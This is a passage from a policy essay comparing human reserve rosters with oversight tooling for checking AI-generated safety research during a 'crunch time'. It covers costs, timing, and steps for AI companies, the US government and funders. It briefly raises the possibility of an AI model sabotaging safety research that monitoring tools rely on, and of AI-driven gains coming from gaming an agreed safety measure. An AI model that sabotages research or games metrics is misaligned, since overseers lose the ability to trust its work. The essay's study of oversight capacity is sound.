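| All 100 come and are as good as insiders | 100 | 200% | 60 |
| Half come, at half effectiveness | 25 | 50% | 30 |
| The same, but briefing takes a tenth of insiders' time | 20 | 40% | 28 |
| A quarter come, at half effectiveness | 12.5 | 25% | 25 |

Nobody has measured how far $6 million of tools would raise s. When the software company used AI to double its output, the load per reviewer also doubled, but that doubling is a poor guide because much of it came from less careful checking. Raising s from 20 to 30 with equally careful checking would be a real achievement, though a smaller gain than many companies claim for AI coding tools.

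The gains from people and tools multiply, so an institution may do better by buying some of each. If half the money bought half the roster and the other half raised s from 20 to 25, output would be 62.5 × 25, or about 1,560, slightly more than from spending it all on either one. This assumes half the money buys half the effect, which is doubtful for tools because an unfinished one may be useless.

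A smaller, better-prepared reserve could improve on this. Suppose twenty people each receive $50,000 a year, costing $3 million over three years. Suppose also that 90% turn up, the standard ALERT set itself, and that regular work with the staff makes them 90% as effective as insiders. They would add about 16 effective people, nearly two thirds of what the hundred add, for half the money. Spending the other $3 million to raise s to 25 would bring output to about 1,655. This depends on the preparation working. At the same turnout, the twenty would need to be about 70% as effective as insiders just to match the cheap roster's value for money.

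Both gains disappear once people stop being the limit, whether because AI labor or chips run short or because new models need little supervision.

Tools have a clear advantage in the years before crunch time. If they are ready after one year and raise s to 30, the same 50 people can oversee 500 more researcher-equivalents during the next two years, provided the institution has that much AI labor. The tools would still be useful if crunch time never came, whereas the retainers would have bought only some training. The roster has some insurance value that the output formula leaves out, because monitoring software would be worthless in the emergency if the model it was built on turned out to be sabotaging research.

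A roster is also easier to abandon than tools. The institution pays $2 million a year and can stop after the first year if agents no longer need many supervisors, whereas most of the cost of tools comes before anybody knows whether they work.

### When crunch time starts and how long it lasts

A reserve saves time over recruiting people after the alarm. Suppose reservists need one month to become useful and people hired in the emergency need seven. Seven months is plausible for a government post if hiring and clearance run one after the other. If the emergency recruits are as good and as numerous as the reservists, the reserve's advantage lasts six months at most. The table shows what the $6 million buys, counting only work that emergency recruits could not have done in time.

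| Length of crunch time | Effective person-months gained | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0 | no gain |
| 3 months | 50 | $120,000 |
| 7 months or more | 150 | $40,000 |

For comparison, the top pay that the US government can normally approve for critical positions in 2026 is $253,100 a year, or about $21,000 a month, according to *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026) from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency. So a large, loosely prepared reserve looks expensive if an institution could hire the same people seven months later. It looks much cheaper if AI companies would already have hired everyone suitable by then. In that case, the reserve would supply 575 effective person-months at about $10,000 each over a two-year crunch time. The case for paying retainers therefore depends heavily on whether they would stop rivals from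 hiring the people retained, and a contract worth $20,000 a year probably would not.

If takeoff were very fast, neither a reserve nor AI labor would help much. Cotra thinks using AI for safety works only if, for at least six months or a year, AI is capable enough to change safety research but not yet uncontrollable. If AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence within days or weeks, people might not notice in time to call anybody. She would like the transition to take ten or twenty years instead of one. With that much time, an institution could train and hire people permanently and would hardly need a reserve. Reserves make most sense if crunch time lasts longer than it takes to brief reservists but is too short for ordinary hiring and training.

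The start date matters as much as the length. Each year of waiting adds $2 million, so if crunch time began in six years, the reserve would cost $12 million, and many of the original members would have changed jobs or lost touch with the field. The reserve could also outlast the shortage it was meant to relieve. *AI safety has 12 months left* estimates that safety talent will stay scarce for perhaps 12 to 18 months. If so, at least half the money spent on a three-year roster would pay for people who were no longer scarce, though the estimate is a guess about safety researchers in general and may be wrong for senior ones.

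Africa expects human judgment to stay valuable for longer, but says a breakthrough in checking claims about alignment could change this quickly. Turning vague worries into precise questions is hard to automate largely because the answers are hard to check, so such a breakthrough would make this work easier to automate, perhaps with little warning. An institution that pays for a reserve of conceptual researchers should probably decide each year whether to renew it, taking progress on checking into account.

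If METR's central estimate means that crunch time has already started, a reserve that takes a year to recruit and vet may come too late. The useful measures would then be those that take weeks, such as interim clearances for people officials already trust, documentation a newcomer could follow, and agreements about which existing staff would move to urgent work.

### What an AI company could do

An AI company has a cheaper source of extra people than any other institution has, because its capability researchers already know its systems. If it moved 25 of them to checking safety work, and they did it as well as the existing safety staff, they would match the hundred-person roster without any retainers. The move would delay the researchers' other work, and competitors would gain from the delay. Cotra expects this pressure to keep companies from moving enough AI labor to safety.

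A company could make the move more likely by deciding in advance who moves, what signal triggers the move, and who takes over the work they leave. It would also need a rule for allocating computing power. Hobbhahn points out that some safety methods need large training runs, and that a team may struggle to get the chips when the rest of the company wants them too. Staff could practice the move for a week each year, which would also show whether capability researchers are good at checking safety work.

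The company also has the best opportunity to build tools, since its staff can test them on unreleased models and real research logs. Outside reservists would still be useful as auditors, but perhaps a dozen would be enough, and they could start part time now.

### What a government could do

Governments have fewer insiders to redeploy, and the US government has begun to build a reserve. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave OPM 120 days to start setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of people from outside government. On December 1, OPM briefly published a draft recruitment website. *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026) describes the draft, based on The Washington Sun's reporting. Volunteers would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department during emergencies, explaining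 where advanced models are reliable and where they fail. They would have to be US citizens with security clearances. An OPM spokesperson said staff had published the draft by mistake.

Five or six months after the order, the government had a draft recruitment page, but OPM was still discussing the conflict-of-interest rules with ethics officials. Volunteers would never advise on matters involving their own employers. A lawyer quoted in the same report said of unpaid expert roles, "It has been tried, and it has been difficult".

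The harder problem is that reservists need permanent staff to work with. Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists called outside advisers a "band aid" if agencies lack skilled people who can spot weak points. The administration has pushed thousands of technology workers out of federal jobs, and more than a thousand employees have left the government's main cybersecurity agency. An IT official at the Agriculture Department said cuts had made keeping a human in the AI loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Reservists sent to such an office might find nobody who could explain how the affected system worked.

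The roster's $2 million a year would pay for almost eight permanent experts at the top critical-position rate, before benefits. That is far fewer than the 25 effective reservists in the example, but the permanent experts would provide about 24 years of labor over the three years before crunch time. They could also prepare briefings and choose the right reservists to call. A government with no such experts should probably hire them first and add a small reserve later, though it might need the reserve sooner for emergency halting orders.

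Redeployment could also help. The US Tech Force, a federal program announced in December 2025, aims to hire about 1,000 technical fellows a year for one to two years. Most will be early in their careers and will work on modernizing government systems. If some of them got clearances and training in evaluating AI models, an agency could move them to an emergency within days. LawAI suggests adding AI evaluation to the program's work, though its reason is that this might attract better applicants. Tools would help too, but only if officials were allowed to use them. Cotra fears that red tape could leave regulators with "horses and buggies" while the companies they regulate have fast cars.

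### What a funder could do

A foundation has money and few staff, so it can choose most freely between people and tools. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, another of Hobbhahn's proposals, describes how a foundation might pay for tools in stages. An organization would first get about $5 million for a year, with $2 million for salaries and overhead and $3 million for computing. It would have to show that safety, on a measure agreed with the funder, kept improving as it spent more on AI labor. If it did, the funder would quickly add $14 million and then $108 million, with only $8 million of the last grant going to people and other overhead. If the improvement came from gaming the measure, the funder would stop.

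The first stage costs less than the three-year roster, and the funder would learn within a year whether the approach worked. A roster provides no such evidence unless somebody runs drills. But the proposal still depends on human judgment. One measure it suggests is the number of misaligned features, or internal concepts, that AI finds inside a model and that a human expert would agree are serious and varied. When the computing budget grows from $3 million to $100 million, somebody has to review many more of these findings. Keeping a few experts on call to check samples would be a good use of a small reserve, and it would cost very little compared with the grant.

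Hobbhahn also wants funders to keep spending in ordinary ways, with more competitive salaries and faster growth at safety organizations. This may be the simplest alternative to a reserve. A researcher funded to work on safety full time keeps gaining experience and needs no retainer. A funder could also ask each organization it supports which staff could switch to urgent work within a week, which projects would stop, and who would decide.
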